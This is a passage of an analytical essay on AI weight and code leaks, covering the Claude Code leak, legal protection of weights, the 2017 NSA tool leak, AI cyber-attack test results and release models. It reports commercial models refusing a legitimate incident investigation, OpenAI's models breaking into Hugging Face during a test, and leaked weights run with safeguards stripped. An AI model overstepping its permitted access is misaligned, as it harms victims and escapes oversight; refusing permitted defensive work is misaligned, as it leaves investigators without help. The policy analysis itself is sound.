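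Mensch also said that the leaked copy was watermarked. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends marking valuable weights so that a developer can always prove authorship from the model itself. One way is to adjust the weights slightly in training so that a secret calculation on them produces a chosen string of digits. If every customer's copy has a different string, the mark can also show whose copy leaked.

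Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. It may have, but only a few customers had the model, so the company could also have found out by asking them. The watermark did not deter the employee, who may not have known about it. It also did not stop anyone from using the model, since the software that runs models doesn't check for watermarks. Before Mensch's statement, one user had converted the compressed file back into a full-size format that was easier to fine-tune. Whether the watermark survived the conversion depends on how Mistral made it, and only someone with the secret could check.

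Mistral did not try to have the files removed. Mensch left a comment on the download page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". This was probably the best response available, because a takedown would have removed only one copy among many, and by acknowledging the model as its own, Mistral got credit for something people admired. Mensch told followers to "stay tuned" for better models, and a month later the company released Mistral Large but kept its weights private.

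Mensch told Fortune (2025) that by March 2025 Mistral's revenue had grown 25-fold in a year and its staff from a few dozen to 200, but he did not give the starting revenue. The company's valuation passed $14 billion that year. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* describes a company that now sells businesses the tools to build on open models. The leak evidently did no lasting damage, but it had never threatened much, because the leaked model was an ageing one derived from Meta's and Mistral was then giving away one nearly as good.

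OpenAI completely reversed a leak in November 2024 because the leakers had only account access. Artists testing Sora, its unreleased video generator, had opened their access to the public to protest unpaid work. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reported that OpenAI apparently cut off all early testers, and the public version then became unavailable.

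### 8,100 repositories

Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, a program that runs on a developer's computer and sends work to the Claude models on Anthropic's servers. The company distributes the program in a compressed form that people can run but cannot easily read. On 31 March 2026, it released a version that included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the readable original. According to Trend Micro, Anthropic's build software creates these files by default, and nobody had listed them for exclusion. Security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted the file, and within hours copies of about 512,000 lines of code had spread across GitHub.

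The leak was the second exposure of Claude Code's source in just over a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, pointed out that it also came days after Anthropic had accidentally revealed the existence of its Mythos model. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the release process had a few manual steps and the team had got one wrong.

The Claude Code leak exposed Anthropic's source code but no model weights. Jenkins's *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (2026) reports that the code revealed the standing instructions the tool gives the model, the way it assembles relevant context, and the loop in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) adds that the code contained dozens of features that looked finished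 but had not been released, such as an assistant that keeps working while its user is idle. Competitors could therefore see Anthropic's plans as well as its methods.

Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that shields hosting companies from liability for their users' copying if they promptly remove material when a copyright owner complains. No judge reviews the complaint first. Anthropic named one repository, GitHub's term for a project's folder, in its notice. Anyone can copy a repository with a click, and GitHub tracks the copies, called forks, as a network. Because this network had more than 100 members and Anthropic had stated that most of the forks infringed as much as the original, GitHub disabled the whole network, about 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). GitHub had taken down 15 after an Anthropic notice in March 2025 (GitHub, 2025).

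Many of the 8,100 disabled repositories contained nothing secret. Anthropic also keeps a public Claude Code repository, with documentation and examples, and the repository it had complained about belonged to the same network, so the takedown also disabled the repositories of developers who had copied only the public material. One of them, known as Theo, had only edited an instructions file. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called such takedowns "neither OK, nor legal". Cherny said they were unintentional. Within hours Anthropic had withdrawn the notice for everything except the named repository and 96 forks, leaving about one in 80 of the disabled repositories down.

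The takedown made direct copies harder to find. By then, Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, had used Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python overnight. Jin published the result on GitHub as claw-code, and more than 100,000 people bookmarked it in a day, a faster rise than that of any earlier project on the site. Similar rewrites let users replace Claude with whichever model they preferred. Criminals also used the leak as bait to spread malicious software.

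Jin called claw-code a "clean-room" rewrite, according to the law firm Bean Kinney. In a traditional clean room, one team studies a program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the program writes new code from the description. For claw-code, one AI system both read the original and wrote the replacement. Jenkins thinks claw-code may therefore be a derivative work, which would need Anthropic's permission, but no court has considered the question. Anthropic aimed its notices at direct copies, and claw-code was still online a month after the leak.

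### Copyright in code that Claude wrote

Anthropic may have had a reason to avoid a court case. Claude reportedly wrote around 90% of Claude Code, and US copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work made entirely by an AI system cannot be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

Claude Code's position is somewhat different, because engineers decided what it should do and presumably chose, corrected and arranged what Claude produced. The US Copyright Office looks for a human who controlled the creative elements of a work, and a legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that Anthropic may well have a valid claim, "but with significant caveats". Copyright most likely covers only parts of the program. Anthropic would then have to show which parts an infringer had copied, and recording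 who or what wrote half a million lines is a lot of work.

The DMCA let Anthropic avoid the issue, because GitHub acts on a complaint without deciding whether the copyright exists. This helps victims of leaks, but only against hosts that obey US law. The doubt about copyright will also apply to more and more software. In October 2026, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported from Anthropic's stock-market filing that Claude now writes 90% of the company's code.

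### Did the leak hurt Claude Code?

The published figures show no effect from the leak. In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) credited Claude Code with 54% of corporate AI coding and $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue, although its data may predate the leak. Two months after the leak, investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

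Growth slowed later in the year. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the third-quarter result, which disappointed some observers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to unpopular model releases and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and does not blame the leak. Total revenue might not reveal a small loss, and rivals may have quietly improved their own tools with what they learned from the leak. Still, a loss large enough to matter to Anthropic would probably have shown up somewhere.

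This is reassuring about leaks of source code but is little evidence about leaks of weights. Anyone who copied Claude Code still needed a model to run it with, and the best match was the one Anthropic was selling. PitchBook also argues that large customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their own systems that switching would be costly. That would still hold for a while after a leak of weights, but customers could then run the same model somewhere else, which they could not do in April 2026.

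### How the law treats weights

Copyright claims are weaker for weights than for source code, even code that an AI system wrote. Henderson and Lemley (2024) give two reasons in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the weights, so they may have no human author in the legal sense. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably nothing more than that.

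Copyright covers programs in machine code, which, like weights, are long strings of numbers that nobody can read. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because machine code is a translation of something a person wrote, while weights are not. A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, but it rarely owns the data, and collecting whatever is on the internet takes little creativity. That argument would also be dangerous for the developer, because authors who are suing AI companies similarly claim that a model contains copies of their work. The software that runs a model is probably copyrighted, but people can easily use other software.

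No court has settled whether copyright protects model weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports no firm precedent and describes such protection as unlikely. European law has a separate right for databases that took a substantial investment to build, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* discusses whether weights might qualify. Weights seem a poor fit because the right is meant for collections of items that are each useful separately, and a single weight means nothing by itself.

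Trade secret law suits weights much better, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) lists it as their normal protection in the United States. The law doesn't require an author or creativity. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) explains that almost any information qualifies if it is valuable because others do not know it, and if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The owner can sue whoever took the secret and anyone who uses it while knowing, or having good reason to know, that it was taken improperly.

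A public leak makes both requirements harder to meet. Once thousands of people have the file, someone who obtains it later can argue that it is no longer a secret. The strength of the developer's claim also depends on how the leak happened. NovelAI could point to a break-in and Mistral to a customer's disobedient employee, but Anthropic published its code itself. The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* argues that this severely damaged any trade secret claim. Readers of the code could also say that they had only examined a product on public sale, which Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* calls a textbook example of lawful reverse engineering. A frontier developer would face similar difficulties if its weights leaked through a misconfigured server, but would be in a stronger position if someone stole them.

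That leaves contracts, which The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* describes as the last real line of defence. A contract can forbid almost anything, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Mistral's customer had presumably agreed to keep miqu private, but the people who downloaded it from Hugging Face had made no agreement. Henderson and Lemley note that users regularly re-upload open-weight models with the licence altered or missing, so the next person to download the file may never see the original terms. Even where a contract applies, an employee who leaked a frontier model could pay for only a tiny part of the loss.

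Developers seldom sue even customers who break their terms. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley could find no company that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its conditions on a model. Companies suspend accounts instead. *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing attributes 5% to 7% of revenue between January and September 2026 to customers who broke its rules, counting what they paid before the company restricted or closed their accounts. Van Ess calculates that this is at least $814 million. Many people therefore ignore the terms even when the developer can cut them off, and after a leak it can't cut off people who run the weights themselves.

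### Whom these remedies reach

A large company has good reasons to avoid leaked weights, even if the owner's legal rights are doubtful. It is easy to find and sue, it has money to pay damages, and a court can order its products off the market. Its customers and investors ask where its technology comes from, and hundreds of employees would know. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises businesses to check the licence even of models that developers give away, for limits on commercial use or on training a competing model, and companies that follow such advice are unlikely to build a product on leaked weights.

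An anonymous hobbyist faces almost none of this. Finding the person behind a username may take a court order in another country, and a successful lawsuit might not recover its costs. A foreign state is even harder to reach, because courts generally give governments immunity for official acts, and a California ruling has no force in a military laboratory abroad. Criminal charges and government orders can do more than private lawsuits, but they also depend on finding someone the authorities can reach.

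Private law would therefore protect much of a frontier developer's income after a leak, since large, law-abiding businesses are among its best-paying customers. It would do very little for security, because lawsuits are least likely to stop the users who worry governments most. Those users would be freer to use the model than a law-abiding competitor or a university whose lawyers had advised against it.

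Laundering could weaken even the commercial protection. A company that would never touch the leaked file might use a model distilled from it, which would have entirely different weights and a plausible history. The distiller could query the leaked copy without limit, because the developer would have no account to close. Claw-code was an early version of the same problem. Within a day, a leaked program had been turned into one that big companies could at least ask their lawyers about using.

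## The 2017 leak of NSA hacking tools and the race to patch

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack software that most outside experts attribute to the US National Security Agency (NSA). It was probably the most destructive leak of a digital capability so far. Within eleven weeks, according to the American and British governments, North Korea and Russia, which had no reason to fear lawsuits or takedown notices, had each built some of the software into an attack that spread around the world.

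### From an auction to a free download

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they posted a sample of tools for breaking into firewalls and offered to auction the rest. Cisco and Fortinet confirmed that the sample worked against some of their products, and The Intercept found a string of characters in the code that also appeared in an unpublished NSA manual leaked by Edward Snowden. The NSA has never confirmed that the tools were its own. Nobody has publicly identified the group or established how it got the tools.

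The auction raised very little. In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers advertised a set of Windows tools and showed some of the file names, which would have let the tools' makers work out what might be released. Microsoft postponed its February security updates, and on 14 March it released a patch, MS17-010, for several flaws in how Windows shares files over a network. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers released the Windows tools for free.

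The most important tool, EternalBlue, exploited one of the flaws that Microsoft had just fixed. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network without anyone clicking a link or opening a file, which made it ideal for a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The package also included control software and a backdoor, so using the tools took much less skill than writing them had. Within two weeks, researchers scanning the internet found the backdoor on tens of thousands of machines.

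| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch | Scale and estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 | |
| 14 April | Shadow Brokers publish the tools | 31 | Backdoor on tens of thousands of machines within two weeks |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 | More than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries; estimates run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion |
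| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 | No reliable count of machines; more than $10 billion by a White House estimate |

WannaCry encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded at least $300 to restore them. It disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm first tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address, which caused new copies of the worm to shut themselves down and slowed its spread within hours of the outbreak.

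NotPetya looked like ransomware too, but its victims had no way to get their files back. It began with a tampered update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used, and it spread through the networks of foreign firms with offices in Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The American drug company Merck put its losses at around $870 million.

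### The patch that people had not installed

Nearly all of WannaCry's victims could have avoided infection. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office reported that the health service's technology agency had told hospitals in both March and April to install the patch.

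Large organisations often have understandable reasons for delay. An update can break the software that runs a scanner or a production line, so staff have to test it first and then take the machine out of use to install it. Some machines are too old to receive updates from the vendor, and others are missing from the organisation's inventory. Publicity helped less than one might expect. NotPetya struck 46 days after WannaCry had made front pages around the world, and in August 2018 a WannaCry variant still halted production at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker.

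NotPetya could spread even to patched computers. Once inside a network, it collected passwords from the infected machine's memory and used them to log in to other machines, so a company that had patched 99 of its 100 computers could still lose them all.

The leak mattered less to attackers who already had the tools. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of some of the tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Windows tools became public. The group had apparently reconstructed them after seeing the NSA use them. It used them quietly against a small number of targets, and global damage came only after publication. This is some evidence against the view that a secret theft is always worse than a public leak, though the value of the intelligence the group gathered is impossible to estimate.

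### Why a leaked model would be harder to patch against

The March patch permanently protected a computer against EternalBlue, but no single update could protect against a leaked model, because a capable model can search a program for unreported flaws, write code to exploit one, and look for another when the vendor fixes it.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder test network, called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)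 reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no planted weakness for the model to find.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute on 1 December, shows how much changed in eight months. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the test network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed theories about where the network might be weak, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its test networks.

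Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware that required the model to find new flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Both models may therefore still be unable to breach the best-protected systems.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that no security team was watching Zero Energy and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It adds that the result does not apply to the public version because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. After a leak, however, anyone who held the weights could also run the model without those safeguards, so the institute's test is closer to their situation than to that of OpenAI's customers.

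The jump would also be large compared with what people can already download. In an American government test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2, then one of the best Chinese open-weight models, scored 21.4. Open-weight models usually match closed ones on cyber tasks after some months, but the AI Security Institute warns that they may not match the most recent advances as quickly.

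### What happened when defenders had the model first

Software has a limited number of flaws at any one time, so if defenders use the model to look for them first, attackers with a copy will find fewer. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give Mythos Preview to selected organisations before anyone else, provides the best evidence so far on whether this works.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American organisations in the Glasswing programme with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The study counted the flaws each firm disclosed per month from October 2025 to September 2026, half a year on either side of the launch, and measured how much faster disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms than at the Chinese ones. This method removes any constant difference between the two groups, such as China's stricter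 disclosure rules, but it assumes that disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both. Their trends did not differ significantly before the Glasswing firms got the model, and a test using a false launch date a year earlier found no effect.

Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of the most damaging flaws rose by about 150%. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. That comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic widened the programme, so it covers only the first two months, when the effect was still growing. Even so, the true effect on firms that already have good commercial AI tools could be well below 120%.

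Vendors kept up with the flaws being found, at least those that became public. Mosk could rule out an increase of more than about 13% in the time vendors took to fix flaws reported by an outside programme. Independent researchers, who did not have the model, found fewer flaws in the Glasswing firms' code and moved on to other companies' products, which probably spread some of the benefit to those companies.

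The evidence on attacks is weaker. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication, and this share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the other large firms. If attackers exploit two flaws out of 100 and later two out of 220, the share falls by more than half without making anyone safer. Mosk calls the fall "suggestive rather than established" and notes that the data cannot rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks. The study shows that defenders found many flaws that attackers were not using. It cannot show how many of them attackers would have found later, or whether users installed the fixes, the step that failed in 2017.

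Attackers did not have Mythos Preview during this work, but a leak would have given it to them while much of the work was unfinished. Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports, based on Anthropic's figures, that six weeks after the launch Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws in open-source projects and told the maintainers about roughly 530, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Six weeks is short, since researchers commonly allow 90 days for a fix, but anyone who obtained the model then could have used it to look for the roughly 1,500 flaws that remained open.

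### Who gains from a release

Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on what each could get without it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a developer that keeps its weights private while other groups eventually get something about as good, by building it, stealing it, distilling it or waiting for somebody else to release it. Each group has its own rate, λ, of getting a substitute. If that rate is constant, the probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*).

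Publishing the weights raises everyone's probability of access to 1. The group's expected gain at time *t*, compared with continued restriction, is therefore

*q* × exp(−λ*t*)

where *q* measures how useful the model is to that group. People who would soon have had a substitute anyway gain little, and people who had no prospect of one gain almost the full value.

Commey's baseline uses λ = 0.70 for defenders and 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals. These are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data. They imply that defenders would wait about 17 months on average for a substitute and adversaries about 13. With *q* set to 1 for everyone, the gains are:

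| Group | λ | Gain after three months | Gain after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | near 0 | near 1 | near 1 |

For the one-year case, exp(−0.70) is about 0.50 and exp(−0.95) is about 0.39. Defenders gain more than the most dangerous attackers because restriction had held defenders back for longer. This is the paper's main argument for openness. If a state already has an equivalent model, its λ is effectively infinite and its gain is zero. Similarly, the 2017 leak added little to what the Chinese group could do with the tools it already had.

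The ordering of the first two groups is fragile. Commey's full baseline assumes that the model is a little more useful to adversaries (*q* = 1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With these numbers, adversaries are ahead for about the first seven months, though defenders are still ahead after a year, by 0.47 to 0.43. WannaCry and NotPetya both came within three months of the leak.

Opportunists, such as fraudsters, small criminal groups and people with a grudge, gain the most in either case. They could not steal model weights or build a model of their own, and a model without safeguards would give them help that a commercial service refuses. But the groups that gain the most capability do not necessarily cause the most harm. After the Shadow Brokers leak, some criminals used EternalBlue to run cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers, which was a nuisance, while two states caused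 most of the damage. Those states had trained staff and clear targets, and the leak gave them the tool they lacked. Commey allows for this by weighting each group's gain by the harm or protection it produces, but nobody has measured these weightings.

### A release without notice

Commey also considers a defender-first release, in which selected defenders get the model some time before the public. The head start works only if they finish putting protection in place before the release and before adversaries find a substitute. Commey gives the probability as

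μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)]

where μ is the speed at which defenders deploy protection, λ is again the adversaries' rate, and τ is the length of the head start in years. At the baseline speed of 2.5, an average deployment takes about five months. A head start of a year then succeeds about 70% of the time and one of three months about 42%. With no head start, τ is zero and so is the probability.

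A leak of an unreleased model would be close to that last case. A leak of a model already in a programme like Glasswing would be less damaging, because some defenders would have been using it for months. The Shadow Brokers leak was closer to the second case. The theft was known, the seller had advertised the tools, and Microsoft had a patch ready 31 days before publication. The NSA could also tell Microsoft exactly which flaws to fix. A developer whose weights had leaked could not do the same, because it would not know every flaw the model could find.

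Defenders would also have to catch up faster than they did in 2017. Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers who exploit a published flaw now do so within a day on average. Organisations take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to finish fixing flaws that the US government knows attackers are using. Only 28 days passed between the 2017 leak and WannaCry. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few hospitals could follow that advice today.

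Attackers can also let a model act by itself more easily than defenders can, because a failed attack usually does them little harm, while a faulty automated fix can shut down the system it was meant to protect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI-enabled attacks will therefore probably grow. In Commey's calculations, when both sides receive the weights on the same day, immediate release is better than a defender-first release only if defenders turn the model into working protection sooner than sophisticated adversaries turn it into attacks.

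The legal risk of using leaked weights would put defenders at a further disadvantage. In the one-year case with equal usefulness, defenders as a group would gain less than sophisticated adversaries if more than about 22% of them could not use the leaked copy. The developer could greatly reduce this disadvantage by opening its own service to every legitimate defender, since it would have much less reason to restrict access after a leak. It would still have to check who they were, which takes time when thousands apply at once.

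Commey does not model leaks separately, but the results for planned releases suggest where a leak would rank. At the baseline values, a defender-first release does best, followed closely by immediate release with safeguards. Keeping the AI model restricted comes third, and release with minimal safeguards comes last by a wide margin. In Commey's model, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though experts can remove them. After a leak, casual users could download a version with the refusals already removed, so a leak would probably rank close to the worst option. The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, restriction was best in 18% of them, and narrowing or widening the permitted ranges moved this share between 8% and 32%.

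### The case against relying on restriction

Many security experts think that restriction already does defenders more harm than good. Their main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face's staff sent more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder to leading commercial models for analysis. The models refused because the records contained real attack code and the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen passwords in the records never left the company.

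Siddharth Yadav argues in a commentary for ORF Middle East that programmes like Glasswing cannot work as a general defence because nobody knows who the next victim will be. Anthropic and the US government approved about 150 organisations, but not Hugging Face. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta has almost no way to get invited, so it would have to defend itself with whatever it could download. In Commey's terms, λ is very low for such defenders, who would gain nearly as much from a release as opportunists would.

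Aspen Digital adds that restriction loses its value as open-weight models improve, because attackers will use those models while law-abiding defenders wait for permission. With better tools, defenders could also exploit the advantages that they can inspect their own systems freely and far outnumber attackers.

These arguments are persuasive about who should have access, but they offer less support for the idea that a leak would help. Aspen Digital itself warns that providing models without people to check the results "delivers noise without signal". Project Glasswing's users had to sift through about 23,000 possible flaws in open-source software to confirm the 1,587 serious ones. A small hospital with leaked weights would have neither the hardware nor the staff to do that, and it would still need its suppliers to write the patches. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on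 commercial models and having a vetted downloadable model ready for emergencies. Developers could also offer identified investigators a less restricted service. Either measure would have solved Hugging Face's problem in July without giving everyone a frontier model.

So far, attackers have not overwhelmed defenders. In May 2026 Google identified an attack that had probably used AI to exploit an unknown flaw. Two months later the security company Sysdig described ransomware run entirely by an AI agent, which rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds when the first version failed. Yet *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that by November experts had seen no general rise in exploitation to match the record number of patches, though the head of the NCSC expected one within months. The lack of a rise may mean that finding flaws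 was never what limited attackers, in which case a leak would change less than the test results suggest. It may also mean that restriction is working, since the strongest models are still behind accounts that their developers can monitor. The evidence does not yet distinguish between the two explanations.

### Harms that no patch can fix

Cyberattacks are unusual among the possible harms because defenders can copy a fix as easily as attackers can copy a tool. Microsoft wrote its patch once and could send it the same day to every supported Windows computer with an internet connection. After WannaCry, it even issued updates for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier. A leaked model might make computer security much worse for a year and still leave the world with better software afterward.

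Biological weapons are different because defenders can't send out a vaccine over the internet as they can a software patch. Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. No new vaccine has been developed faster, yet at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. If someone used a leaked model to help make a dangerous pathogen, defenders with the same model might design a vaccine more quickly, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people while the disease spread.

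A model is also much further from causing biological harm by itself. Software carried out the whole attack in the Zero Energy test, but a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and many would-be attackers would fail for lack of these whatever advice they had. How much a model helps them is therefore disputed. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI decided they could no longer rule out that their best models would help meaningfully, and as a precaution they added stronger safeguards, including filters that a leaked copy would lack.

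The probability of a catastrophe from any one user may be very small, but a leak increases the number of users and removes the chance to notice what they are doing. Commey's model counts a catastrophe in a separate term for irreversible losses, and if that term is large enough, it outweighs any benefit to defenders. The model does not specify how large the term should be.

Most useful biological defences have to be in place before a leak. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check what customers order, and governments can monitor sewage for new diseases, stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation in public buildings. These measures take years, and they also protect against natural outbreaks. A biologically capable model would remain available after a leak, so the danger from it could grow as laboratory equipment became cheaper and more automated, whereas the danger from EternalBlue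 shrank as people patched their computers.

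## What DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 show about competition

A leak would give the weights to a developer's competitors as well as to attackers. No leading company has had its best model leak, but two Chinese companies have deliberately published theirs. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models came close to the best closed ones, so their releases give some idea of how a market behaves when near-frontier weights become free. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, compared the two releases for the Bank of Italy.

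### A cheap model and an expensive one

R1 had 671 billion weights and used about 37 billion of them for each token. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek said that training R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. That was about a fourteenth of the estimates for GPT-4. Outside analysts doubted DeepSeek's figure, but it was the one available to investors.

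K3 was about four times as large as R1, with 2.8 trillion weights. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on a combined index of reasoning, coding and knowledge, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $30 for Sol and $50 for Fable.

K3 was less of a bargain than those prices suggest, because it used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to do the same work. Running all the tests in the index cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with Sol and $5,631 with Fable. The same tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2, a weaker open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. K3 was also less than half as fast as Sol or Fable.

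Moonshot offered K3 through its own service from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The weights are 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), close to the size a leaked frontier model might be.

### How investors reacted

Taboga measured how far prices moved between the close of the first day and the close of the last day of each period:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
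|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not available | −1.8% |

The American market as a whole fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In Taboga's reading, R1 made investors think that if DeepSeek could train and run such a good model for so little money, the industry might need far fewer chips than people had assumed. Nvidia sells most of those chips. K3 didn't suggest that demand for chips would fall. It was another model at roughly the going price, and it did the most damage to companies that sold similar models and little else, such as Zhipu, which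 had made the best open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba also publishes strong models, but it earns its money from shopping and cloud computing, and its shares barely moved.

This reading is plausible but unproven. Both periods fell in an earnings season. In July investors were also reassessing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga did not try to separate the effect of the models from the rest of the news, which could have pushed prices in either direction. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are even weaker evidence, since they come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges.

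The July period ended ten days before anyone could download K3, so investors were reacting to a strong new competitor and a promise of free weights. They may have believed the promise, but the prices cannot show how much it contributed to the fall.

A leak would reveal the model's size and design, from which outsiders could estimate what it costs to run and how much profit its developer makes on each token. Investors would also have reason to ask whether the developer could protect its next model. Companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot might suffer too, because a better model than theirs would be available for free. A repeat of Nvidia's fall in January 2025 seems unlikely, because a leak would not show that training had become cheap.

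### What customers pay for besides weights

Taboga explains the pattern of losses by complementary assets, the things a seller of AI needs besides weights. Most customers buy a working service, which includes software that gives the model the right information and lets it use tools, a connection to search engines or company records, enough chips to answer quickly, and promises about security and reliability. Publishing the weights gives away none of this, and it does not make it easier for customers to switch from a tool such as Claude Code to another.

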